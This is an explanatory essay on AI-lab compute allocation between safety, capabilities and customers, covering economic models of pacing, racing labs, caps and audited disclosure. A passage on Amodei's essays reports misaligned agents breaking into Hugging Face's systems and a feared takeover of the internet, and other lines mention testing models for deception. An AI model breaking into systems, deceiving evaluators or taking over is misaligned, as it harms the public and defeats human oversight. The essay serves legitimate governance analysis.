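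With this budget, when the safety compute is spent matters more than where it comes from. Spending it early lowers the risk by nearly 7 percentage points compared with spending a constant share. Letting the twelve-stage plan also cut capabilities research lowers the risk by at most another 0.9 points, and by almost nothing if customers can use all the freed chips.

Larger budgets change this, because the more compute customers lose, the more they value what remains. Once they have lost about 30 percent of the value of their services, taking compute from capabilities research sacrifices less value, even if customers could use every chip freed from that research. At a 69 percent budget, the best twelve-stage plan that takes compute only from customers leaves a 30 percent risk. Plans that also cut capabilities research leave a 21 percent risk, or 14.5 percent if customers can't use the freed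 chips.

### When capabilities research has more than 64 percent

The better source also depends on the starting split. If capabilities research has 65 percent of compute instead of 50, one percentage point is a smaller fraction of it, so losing that point delays the end of the period by 0.09 months instead of 0.11. This raises the funding threshold from 63.5 to 97.4 percent. Safety would still have 5 percent of compute after the period ends, so customers could get at most 95 percent, and capabilities research is the better source however many chips customers could use. This is true whenever research starts with more than about 64 percent of compute. If it starts with less than 42 percent, customers are the better source even if they couldn't use the freed chips.

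Capabilities research may take more or less than 64 percent of an actual lab's compute. Gan calculates from Anthropic's filing for its public offering that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. He concludes from the remaining 73 percent or more that extra safety compute should come out of capabilities work. But that 73 percent includes safety research, free users and the company's internal use of its models. If safety took 4 points, and free users and internal use unrelated to research took 5 or more, capabilities research would have 64 percent or less. Gan acknowledges that he can't rule this out from his figure.

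Like the filing, evidence on how customers respond to prices supports taking compute from capabilities research. The square root in Gan's measure of services implies that a 1 percent fall in price would raise customers' use by 2 percent. Estimates he cites from the market for language models put the short-run increase at just above 1 percent. If that is right, the value of extra services falls much faster than he assumes, and the case for taking compute from capabilities research is far stronger than in his main example. Customers may respond more over a longer period, as new uses develop.

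The AI Futures Project would go much further than any of Gan's small-budget plans. It suggests minimum shares of 70 percent for external customers and 25 percent for safety research, which leaves 5 percent for capabilities. In Gan's equations, cutting capabilities to that share from the first month would delay the end of the period by about 15 months. That exceeds his 12-month limit, which reflects the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American labs stopped. But the AI Futures Project assumes spillover that doubles the effective capabilities share to 10 percent, which would shorten the delay to about 10 months, within the limit.

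### Early or late

In Gan's plans, "early" means at low capability, which lasts for most of the 18 months because progress accelerates so sharply. The two-stage plan switches when capability reaches 0.3, at month 12. The twelve-stage plan lowers safety's share to 5 percent when capability reaches 0.5, at about month 15. At full speed, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. A lab following either plan would therefore give safety a large share for most of the period, then cut it just before the most dangerous part.

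Safety compute helps more when it is used early, because knowledge gained early protects more of what follows, and safety work done in the last weeks has little time to help. Customers also give up less if the lab takes their chips early, when the lab has fewer chips and weaker models. Under Gan's main assumptions, the ratio of safety compute to customer compute should fall by at least 10 percent a month, as long as neither share has hit a limit.

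The AI Futures Project argues for the opposite timing for slowing capabilities. It cares most about slowing down late, because going too fast is riskier then and more capable AI systems can do more of the safety research. It says that holding capabilities compute to a constant low share gains most of its extra time at relatively low capability levels, where time is worth less.

Part of the disagreement is about how much a month of safety work yields. In his baseline, Gan assumes it yields the same at every capability level, even though AI makes capabilities research ten times as fast. He calculates that safety research would have to become more than 3.2 times as productive over the period for a rising ratio of safety to customer compute to be right, and even that might not be enough. He tests a threefold rise, which never reverses the result by itself. Safety research could pass the 3.2 threshold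 if AI systems help it as much as they help capabilities research.

The case for spending early also depends on early knowledge remaining useful. The baseline assumes that a safety method developed at the start works equally well on the much stronger models at the end. Gan also tries a case in which half of the protection from initial knowledge is lost by the end. Risk is then 87 percent at full speed, and a constant safety share of 14.5 percent lowers it only to 77 percent. When he combines this loss with a threefold rise in productivity, it becomes possible that the ratio should rise at some point. Experiments on today's models give little idea of how much of what researchers learn will carry over.

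A lab could reasonably do some of both. Work that takes a long time or that later research will build on is best done early, as is any work that would help supervise the first systems able to automate coding. Tests of whether a new AI model is deceptive can't start until that model exists. Gan's model includes only one kind of safety research, so a lab can't use it to decide how to divide the money between these kinds of work.

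### Spillovers and rules fixed in advance

A regulator would probably have to fix the shares before knowing how well safety research works. Gan studies this problem using 13 versions of the future. In some, safety research is less productive or its results lose value on stronger models. In others, safety work also advances capabilities, or danger continues after the 18 months. He looks for the constant shares that a regulator would regret least, where regret is how much lower the risk would have been if the regulator had known which version was true.

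With the 11.5 percent budget, and if customers can use all the freed chips, the safest split is 50 percent for capabilities, 14.5 percent for safety and 35.5 percent for customers. In all ten versions without spillover, knowing more would not have helped anyone choose better constant shares. Lower productivity makes the world more dangerous, but it doesn't change which split within the budget is safest.

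Spillover does change it, because of its effect on customers. If a unit of safety compute does a fifth as much for capabilities as a unit of capabilities compute, the fixed shares make capabilities progress only about 2 percent faster than at full speed, and the risk rises from 58.1 to 58.7 percent. But customers get the better models and the freed chips a little sooner, which makes up for part of what they lost. A regulator who had known this could have assigned more compute to safety and lowered the risk to about 53 percent. Nearly all of the regret therefore comes from having protected customers' services too much.

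On these numbers, finding out how much safety work advances capabilities is worth more than finding out how productive it is. Knowing the spillover would reduce the worst regret from 5.9 points to zero, while knowing whether productivity is weak wouldn't reduce it at all. Gan assumes that the regulator could learn the spillover perfectly and without effort, but mixed projects are hard to classify, which suggests that measuring it would take work and leave some uncertainty. The result also concerns constant shares, chosen from a fixed list of possibilities that all have the same underlying danger.

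### Which results survive other assumptions

The AI Futures Project gave the 75 and 40 percent figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how hard alignment is. If safety research were more productive, so that a 12-month pause lowered the risk to 30 percent instead of 40, the twelve-stage plan would leave a risk of 43 percent. If the pause lowered the risk only to 50 percent, the plan would leave 58 percent.

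A lower starting risk reduces the risk that remains under each plan. If full speed carries a 25 percent risk and a pause helps in the same proportion, the constant 14.8 percent share leaves a 16 percent risk and the twelve-stage plan leaves 14 percent. From a starting risk of 5 percent, they leave 3.1 and 2.6 percent. The preferred source of compute stays the same because it depends on the ratio of one hazard reduction to another.

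The risk figures change much more if the underlying danger stays fixed and safety research is less productive than Gan assumes. At a quarter of the baseline productivity, the probability of catastrophe is 98 percent at full speed, and a constant safety share of 14.5 percent lowers it only to 97 percent.

The baseline also assumes that all danger ends when capability reaches 1, for example because an expert-level AI under human control can help align its successors. If the state risk at that point continued at a quarter of its strength and faded only as safety knowledge grew, the same share would leave a risk of 85 percent. If it continued at full strength, the risk would be 99 percent. So even someone who accepts the 75 percent figure can't use the fall from 75 to 51 percent as a forecast of what moving compute would achieve.

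Which source of extra safety compute is cheaper depends more on the economic assumptions than on the assumed level of danger. The table shows the funding threshold under different assumptions and the cheaper source in two cases.

| Assumption | Funding threshold | Customers can use all freed chips | Customers can't use a larger share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63.5% | Customers | Capabilities |
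| Full-speed risk between 5 and 90% | 63.5% | Customers | Capabilities |
| Full-speed period of 9 or 36 months | about 61% | Customers | Capabilities |
| Danger continues after the period | at most 66.2% | Customers | Capabilities |
| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 116% | Capabilities | Capabilities |
| Value of services rises with the fourth root of compute | 240% | Capabilities | Capabilities |
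| Capabilities progress proportional to compute | 41.1% | Customers | Customers |
| Safety research a tenth as productive | 38.2% | Customers | Customers |

A threshold above 100 percent means capabilities research is the better source of extra safety compute, however much customers can use. This happens when dedicated compute adds little to safety learning, because moving chips into safety then achieves less, which makes giving researchers more time relatively more useful. At a tenth of the baseline productivity, the harm from extra exposure outweighs the benefit of extra time, so slowing capabilities is no longer the better way to reduce hazard.

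The advantage of using safety compute early holds in more of these tests. When Gan varies how much of the danger is state risk, how late it comes, how much the pause helps and how high the full-speed risk is, the twelve-stage plan always beats a constant share. The margin is 0.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and it is smallest when the risk is low to begin with. All of these versions are based on the assumption that safety research is equally productive at every capability level, which favours using the compute early.

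One of Gan's checks shows how easily such a model can produce a false result. If customers' share of the chips returns to 45 percent when the period ends, even though they could use more, a two-stage plan appears to cut the risk to 38.6 percent. The plan nearly stops capabilities research halfway and gives customers 93 percent of the chips for as long as possible. Delay then benefits customers, and the extra services make more safety work possible. The gain disappears if the lab can also give customers those chips after finishing, so Gan rejects the result.

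The model also has only one lab, which follows whatever split the regulator sets. A rival appears in it only as the 12-month limit.

### Earlier models of growth and safety

Economists had asked how to divide research between progress and safety before anyone applied the question to a lab's chips. In *Life and Growth* (Jones, 2016), society divides its scientists between ideas that raise consumption and ideas that save lives. An earlier version, Jones (2013), introduces the problem with what he calls a Russian roulette model. Research usually raises consumption by a fraction g, but with a small probability π it kills everyone who took the risk. Continuing is worthwhile roughly when

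g > π / (1 − π) × value of life

where the value of life is the worth of a period of living, measured as a multiple of that period's consumption.

Suppose research raises consumption by 2 percent and has a 0.1 percent chance of disaster. It is worth continuing as long as life is worth less than about 20 times consumption. That multiple keeps rising if extra consumption loses value as people get richer. In one standard formula, the value of an extra unit falls by three quarters whenever consumption doubles. Under that formula, a society that starts with a multiple of 5 reaches 20 when it is 3.5 times as rich, and should stop the research at that point.

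Jones's fuller model adds research that makes life safer. Society then doesn't have to stop, but as it gets richer it moves scientists from consumption research to safety research, and consumption might grow by 1 percent a year instead of a possible 4 percent. NBER Reporter (2013) summarises evidence of such a shift in research spending and patents over the previous 40 years, with the caveat that research is classified imperfectly in the data.

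Leopold Aschenbrenner extended this approach to dangers that threaten everyone at once, in a model he first wrote alone and that Trammell and Aschenbrenner later developed into their theory of growth and risk. In the 2019 draft,

hazard = constant × C^ε / H^β

where C is total consumption and H is total spending on safety goods, from pollution control to secure laboratories. Suppose society always gives the same fraction of its scientists and workers to safety. Consumption and safety then grow at the same rate in the long run, so the ratio between them stays constant, but the hazard may not. If ε is 0.5 and β is 0.4, doubling both raises the hazard by 7 percent. If the two exponents are the other way round, it falls by 7 percent. A fixed safety share is therefore enough only if safety is at least a little more powerful at reducing danger than consumption is at creating it.

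In both growth models, a society that chooses well shifts toward safety over time if the value of extra consumption falls fast enough. Gan's lab instead starts with a large safety share and cuts it. Gan attributes the difference to three of his assumptions: the regulator gives customers' services the same weight however plentiful they become, danger ends after 18 months, and safety learning depends on the share of compute, not the amount. The growth models describe societies getting richer over decades and set no date when the danger ends. A country could sensibly do both, spending more on safety each decade and, within a short and dangerous transition, doing most of that period's safety spending near the beginning.

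### How much to spend altogether

Gan takes the budget as given. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, estimated how large it should be for society as a whole. He noted that the United States gave up about 4 percent of a year's GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent, and that many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. His formula is

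safety spending / consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. For a rough lower estimate, Jones uses 0.01 for effectiveness and 1 percent for the risk. US agencies value an average American life at around $10 million, or about 180 times annual consumption per person. Multiplying 0.01, 1 percent and 180 gives 1.8 percent.

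His full model has a 1 percent risk of extinction, faced once, after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. These figures place no value on future generations. Including as many future people as are alive today, and valuing their lives twice as much because they are just beginning, raises the best level of spending to 29.5 percent of GDP a year.

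Because the inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values. Optimal safety spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. It was zero in 33 percent of them, which happens when the risk is very small or spending does little to reduce it. In his main example, spending nothing would be best if safety spending were only a fifth as effective as he assumed.

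One percent of US GDP is roughly $290 billion a year, about seven times what Anthropic would spend on compute and infrastructure in a year at its pace in the third quarter of 2026. Even if Anthropic used every chip for safety research, it would supply only a small part of the spending that Jones's model implies in most cases. However, his figure covers anything that reduces the risk, and he has no evidence that safety research could use that much money without becoming much less effective than he assumes. The simulations give a wide range of answers, and we can't tell which is right until somebody measures how much risk a given amount of safety work removes.

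Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips and use the revenue to fund safety research. Gan leaves out such a tax because he takes the number of chips as given. The tax would slow capabilities by making compute more expensive, and it would fund safety work without relying on a lab's own budget. But safety researchers use the same chips, so they would also pay the tax unless the government exempted them, which would require deciding which work counts as safety.

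## Competition between labs and common rules for the split

In Gan's single-lab model, a regulator sets the split. In practice several labs each set their own, so a lab that moves compute to safety changes the field's ratio much less than its own. Suppose five equal labs each have 100 research chips and use 6 for safety and 94 for capabilities, the division Anthropic measured in July. If one of them doubles its safety chips to 12, its own ratio of safety to capabilities compute rises from 0.064 to 0.136. Across all five labs, safety compute rises from 30 chips to 36 and capabilities compute falls from 470 to 464, so the ratio rises by only 22 percent. If the rate of progress in each area is proportional to the square root of its compute, the ratio of safety progress to capabilities progress rises by 10 percent. That gain would disappear if the other four labs moved chips from serving customers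 to capabilities research and raised their capabilities compute by a little over a quarter.

The totals also obscure a difference between capabilities and safety work. The most capable model anywhere determines when AI becomes dangerous, so one lab's restraint doesn't delay that date if another lab is equally far along. A lab's extra safety research protects other labs' models only if it shares the results and the other labs use them.

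### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first advanced AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

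Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing to another team. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

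If μ is at least e × n, they choose full safety. The table gives the probability of disaster when μ is 1, calculated from the formulas for three levels of information.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. Teams that know only their own capability cut corners on safety when they are weak. When all capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners if the second team is close behind. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but can lower it when skill matters a great deal. With μ at 5, enmity at 0.5 and teams knowing only their own capability, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five, because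 a weak team is less likely to win against more opponents.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models the same trade-off as a division of resources. Each firm splits a limited supply between speed, which raises its chance of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and safety, which makes catastrophe less likely but delays arrival. When more firms share the same total, more of it goes to speed, which lowers the industry's ratio of safety to capabilities. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. In a summary by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

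Other assumptions can reverse the effect of adding competitors. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) analysed players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. Two competitors are enough to create the danger, but adding more makes the competition less reckless.

### What a month of speed is worth to a lab

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* puts competing labs into Gan's scenario of very fast progress. Each lab chooses one capabilities share for the whole period, keeps 5 percent of its compute for safety and gives the rest to customers. If T is the number of months a lab takes to finish,

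chance of winning the prize = e^(−κT) / (sum of e^(−κT) over all labs)

payoff = e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (prize × chance of winning + stake)

The prize is commercial leadership, and the stake is a lab's value without it. H is the average of the labs' cumulative hazards, since a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. The discount rate r is 0.25 percent a month. The parameter κ determines how much finishing early helps a lab. At Gan's value of 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

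Consider one of three equal labs deciding whether to finish a month sooner. It gains 0.25 percent because it waits less for its payoff and 2.5 percent from better odds of the prize, or 2.75 percent in all. Its speed adds hazard, but its own work accounts for only a third of the industry's hazard. It therefore keeps speeding up until a month saved by all three labs would add three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent, to cumulative hazard. A common rule moves every lab's date together. Nobody's odds of the prize change, and the rule takes the whole hazard into account, so it stops at 0.25 percent. With V as the hazard added per month saved, N as the number of labs and π as the prize's share of the industry's total value (half, in this case),

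race: V = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

common rule: V = r

Safety learning continues at the same monthly rate in all these cases, so if the same gain in capability takes twice as long, it comes with twice as much safety learning. The last column of the table compares the ratios of rates on this basis.

| Case | Capabilities share | Months | Probability of catastrophe | Ratio of rates, race = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
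| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 | 75% | 1 |
| Three labs, prize awarded by lottery | 0.33% | 55 | 12% | 3.1 |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% | 3.8 |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% | 1.7 |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 | 53% | 1.5 |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 | 81% | 0.8 |

Gan assumed that racing labs use 50 percent of compute for capabilities and chose κ to produce that result, so the model can't predict how fast real labs would race. It does show that competition for the prize and indifference to other labs' losses reinforce each other. Without the contest for the prize, labs would use 0.33 percent. If they competed for it but counted all the hazard they caused, they would use 3.1 percent.

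If the full-speed risk is 25 percent, the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. If that risk is below about 12 percent, or the period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes labs choose 50 percent. The figures for two to five labs also assume that adding labs does not change the industry's hazard at any given share. If each lab instead adds its own fixed hazard, labs may slow down as their number grows, but total risk still rises with each added lab, up to the five that Gan tested.

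### When one lab slows down

If only one of Gan's three labs adopts the common rule's share, its two rivals slow from 50 to 35 percent. Each rival now has about an even chance of winning the prize, so a month's lead adds less to what it already expects to win. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction if all three labs adopted that share. A milder commitment to 10 percent by one lab lowers the probability to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three made it.

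Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a credible commitment to go slowly should make rivals slow down. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small cut by one lab by slowing down if the prize is more than N × (N − 2) times the stake, where N is the number of labs, and by speeding up if it is less. This threshold is 3 with three labs and 8 with four. Gan assumes a prize of exactly 3 times the stake, so with three labs a very small cut by one has no effect on the others.

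These labs choose their speed once and can't punish a rival that breaks an understanding. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety advances at a constant rate over time that neither firm controls, and disaster is possible only while the more capable firm is ahead of safety. Suppose that racing would raise both firms' profits by 20 percent a year, and that keeping pace with safety means going half as fast, so profits grow by 10 percent. Both firms then prefer that they both keep pace with safety rather than both race if racing carries a hazard of disaster above 10 percent a year.

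Firms that prefer pacing may still race. When the hazard is low, each firm races regardless of what it expects the other to do. At intermediate levels, the firms may race or pace, depending on what each expects. When the hazard is high, both firms racing is no longer an equilibrium. Faster safety progress and more patient firms both favour pacing. Secrecy works against pacing because a firm that can hide its internal models for longer can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found that information increased the danger in their model of a race, but the teams in that model could not respond to one another's moves.

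### Better safety research and faster labs

Safety progress can also lead labs to speed up. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a model by Robert Trager and colleagues in which every company learns of a breakthrough that makes AI systems safer at little cost, yet the systems they deploy may still be as risky as before. The reason is risk compensation, as when a seat belt encourages someone to drive faster. A lab that was holding back out of caution can use the breakthrough to build a more capable system without taking more risk than before, and competition pushes it to do so.

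Companies already pushing capability to its practical limit cannot respond to safety improvements by pushing it further, so every improvement lowers their risk. Safety research therefore most reliably reduces risk at the companies that care least about safety. Cautious companies may need a large breakthrough before they become safer. In special cases, safety improvements raise total risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice.

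Gan's race model gives a rough estimate of the effect. If safety research becomes 25 percent more productive and labs keep putting 50 percent of their compute into capabilities, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 63 percent. But labs respond by raising that share to 61 percent, which brings the probability back up to 66 percent. This response cancels about a quarter of the benefit, and at most about a third for the larger improvements Gan tried. Labs can also shift compute to capabilities when safety research becomes less productive. At three quarters of the baseline productivity, waiting protects them so little that they put 95 percent of their compute into capabilities.

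The price of compute matters too. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, assumed that

performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α / performance^θ

where A and B are constants and "safety" means the odds of avoiding a disaster. A higher θ means that more capable systems are harder to make safe. Among identical labs, a higher price makes disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both one half, as with square-root returns. If θ is 1.5, doubling both kinds of compute multiplies safety by 0.84, so making compute scarcer helps. At a θ of 0.5, the same doubling multiplies safety by 1.19 and scarcity does harm. Jensen and colleagues checked this numerically at many parameter values and did not prove it.

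A tax on AI chips, the idea Jones raised, could therefore help or hurt even before anyone decides how to spend the revenue. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the danger depends on the number of firms. With few firms, it can make the outcome safer.

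### The arguments over pacing

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing capabilities progress now. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, agents as misaligned as those that broke into Hugging Face's systems, but more capable, could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps. First, every frontier lab would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Coordination would let developers take time for safety work without giving up their commercial position or the United States' lead.

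In his November essay, Amodei proposed legislation with five parts, including pacing and a speed limit to prevent AI from taking over its own development entirely. He still rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks AI can be built safely, wants its benefits, and does not want authoritarian states to build it first.

Other lab leaders, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, soon supported the September proposal, according to Fudenberg and Koh. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that urges the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for it. OpenAI had already paused some of its training in August. Companies have a reason to ask for limits on themselves because, as Bueno de Mesquita points out, a rule for the whole industry relieves each firm of the pressure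 to sacrifice safety to keep up.

Some critics are most concerned about the harm from delay, and Amodei makes this argument himself. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, many people would die because of a year's delay. A common rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff, as Gan's does, leaves out both these deaths and the deaths of people outside the labs in a catastrophe.

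Others, including Cory Doctorow, warn that government limits would mostly protect established companies and their profits. The race models give this worry some support, since in most of them the race slows when there are fewer competitors. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues even count consolidation among the policies that can improve welfare. Labs that agree to slow down may also break competition law, and Amodei says this is why some forms of coordination would need government help. Gan suggests treating agreements on research speed and safety separately from agreements on prices or output.

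The most common objection concerns rivals abroad. Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, thought in 2024 that a safety treaty between the United States and China would be extremely unstable, because breaking out of it would be too easy and a country that fell months behind might never catch up. On this view, each country does best by racing, whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that people overestimate the gains from winning and that racing makes the other side more likely to race.

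Amodei wants to seek agreement with China while keeping export controls on chips. *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (Internet Governance Project, 2026) calls it incoherent to seek global governance with a country while denying it advanced semiconductors. The two aims do conflict in a negotiation, but export controls may also lengthen the American lead, which would give American labs more time to go slower safely. A domestic rule can achieve only as much as that time allows. In Gan's race, a common rule that can delay the finish by no more than 12 months still leaves a 47 percent risk.

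Other critics think the labs' own steps are too weak. Amodei calls his strategy a race to the top, in which Anthropic shows that careful practices are possible and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. He admits that this works best when Anthropic is in the lead, and that its being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers Anthropic's best practice "still woefully inadequate" and too little to justify the extra speed, especially since a lab could set the same example from second place. The White House Accord also leaves the pace unchanged in Gan's race, because its signatories can still choose any capabilities share.

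### Floors on safety and caps on capabilities

A common rule can set a minimum for safety compute, which raises the numerator of the ratio of rates, or a maximum for capabilities compute, which lowers the denominator. The details of a minimum matter a good deal once labs respond to it. The table shows how long the period lasts, and how much the labs learn about safety for the same gain in capability, when each of several rules applies to every lab in Gan's scenario. The values are calculated from his equations.

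| Rule | Safety share | Capabilities share | Months | Ratio of rates, no rule = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 5% | 50% | 18.0 | 1 |
| Floor of 25% of all compute, capabilities unchanged | 25% | 50% | 18.0 | 1.62 |
| Same floor, labs speed up | 25% | 75% | 15.8 | 1.42 |
| Safety gets a third of research compute, research total unchanged | 18.3% | 36.7% | 19.8 | 1.60 |
| Same rule, research takes all compute | 33.3% | 66.7% | 16.4 | 1.63 |
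| Cap of 15% on capabilities, safety unchanged | 5% | 15% | 25.4 | 1.41 |
| Cap of 15% and floor of 25% | 25% | 15% | 25.4 | 2.28 |

If racing labs must use at least 25 percent of all compute for safety, the level the AI Futures Project hopes to reach eventually, they use the remaining 75 percent for capabilities. The rule is still worth having because it lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent. The labs' response is extreme because they earn nothing from serving customers in this model. Real labs depend on revenue and would probably speed up less.

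If safety must receive a minimum share of research, such as the third that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for in 2024, safety research has to grow with capabilities research. A lab that wants two more chips for capabilities research must add one for safety. The ratio of rates therefore stays at about 1.6 even if labs put all their compute into research. Faster progress is still more dangerous if society needs calendar time to adapt. The proposal also applies to spending rather than compute and counts work on ethical use, so a lab could meet it with less safety research than the table assumes.

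Caps slow AI progress directly. Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think this is most likely too little to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the year to set up a more durable system. Gan's equations give somewhat shorter delays for a cut to 15 percent, about 7 months from a starting share of 50 percent and 9 months from 66 percent. The two estimates do not cover quite the same period.

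A cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research restrains it only temporarily, because total compute keeps growing. If a lab's compute doubles every six months and the lab cuts the capabilities share from 50 to 15 percent, capabilities research will be back to its original amount of compute in about ten months. A cap on the number of chips would avoid this problem, but it would need revision as chips improve. Dean and Larsen count the inference of internal agents that do capabilities research, so their cap would also limit how much a lab could replace experiments with AI labour.

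In the worked example, capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 percent of compute, while research with minimal effects on capabilities, which includes safety research, rises from 4 to 11 percent. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, whose share rises from 19 to 51 percent. If all the non-capabilities research is for safety, the ratio of safety to capabilities compute rises about ninefold. If the rate of progress in each area is proportional to the square root of its compute, the ratio of safety progress to capabilities progress roughly triples, with a factor of 1.7 from more safety research and 1.8 from less capabilities research.

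A cap limits what labs can do with their compute, but it doesn't remove the reason to race. In Gan's analysis, that reason would disappear if every lab published its capabilities findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, so each would slow to the common rule's pace without being required to. In practice, labs would publish late or withhold some findings, and foreign competitors could also read what was published.

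### Audited compute disclosure

Labs that obey a common cap finish together, so a lab that secretly exceeds it gains an advantage. In Gan's race, if three labs agree to a cap of 15 percent and one uses 25 percent, that lab finishes a little over three months before the others and its chance of the prize rises from 33 to 39 percent. Labs will be reluctant to accept a cap unless they can check that their rivals are keeping to it. Dean and Larsen propose that each company regularly disclose how it uses its compute and that an independent auditor verify the disclosures.

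As Dean and Larsen describe it, the first step is for a company to log every job on its chips in one database, with the chip-hours, type of chip and time. For research jobs, it also records who owns the job, which code and data it uses, and which agent started it or which further jobs it launched. When agents do much of the work, these last records let an auditor trace a large experiment back to its origin. For customers' use of a model, the company records the account and whether it will train on the results. It also records the text of the exchange, unless it has agreed with the customer not to keep it.

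Next, the company converts the hours on different chips to a common unit, such as H100 hours, and sorts the jobs. AI classifiers and people together decide which jobs count as capabilities work under the broad definition that Dean and Larsen prefer. Compute that serves customers also counts if the company trains on the results. In their example, this adds 2 percentage points to the 64 percent for capabilities research. They list idle chips separately, including spares, machines under repair and new racks not yet in use. Idle chips make up 7 percent of the total in the example.

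The company then publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, conversion rates, estimated error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it counted as non-capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to appear. If a tenth of that compute went to capabilities, a sample of 30 would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one such project, though readers would still have to recognise it from the company's description.

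Companies could game the system, so Dean and Larsen want false statements to carry a penalty. They would start with the safety frameworks companies publish under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and later move to financial filings or a dedicated law that makes companies liable. Liability would give executives a reason to check their numbers carefully.

Gan cites research suggesting that chip monitoring can verify compliance with rules on large training runs and that cloud providers can tell training from inference. Neither method distinguishes safety research from capabilities research, so a cap on capabilities research that includes all doubtful cases is easier to enforce than a floor for safety research, which requires someone to certify that the work counts as safety.
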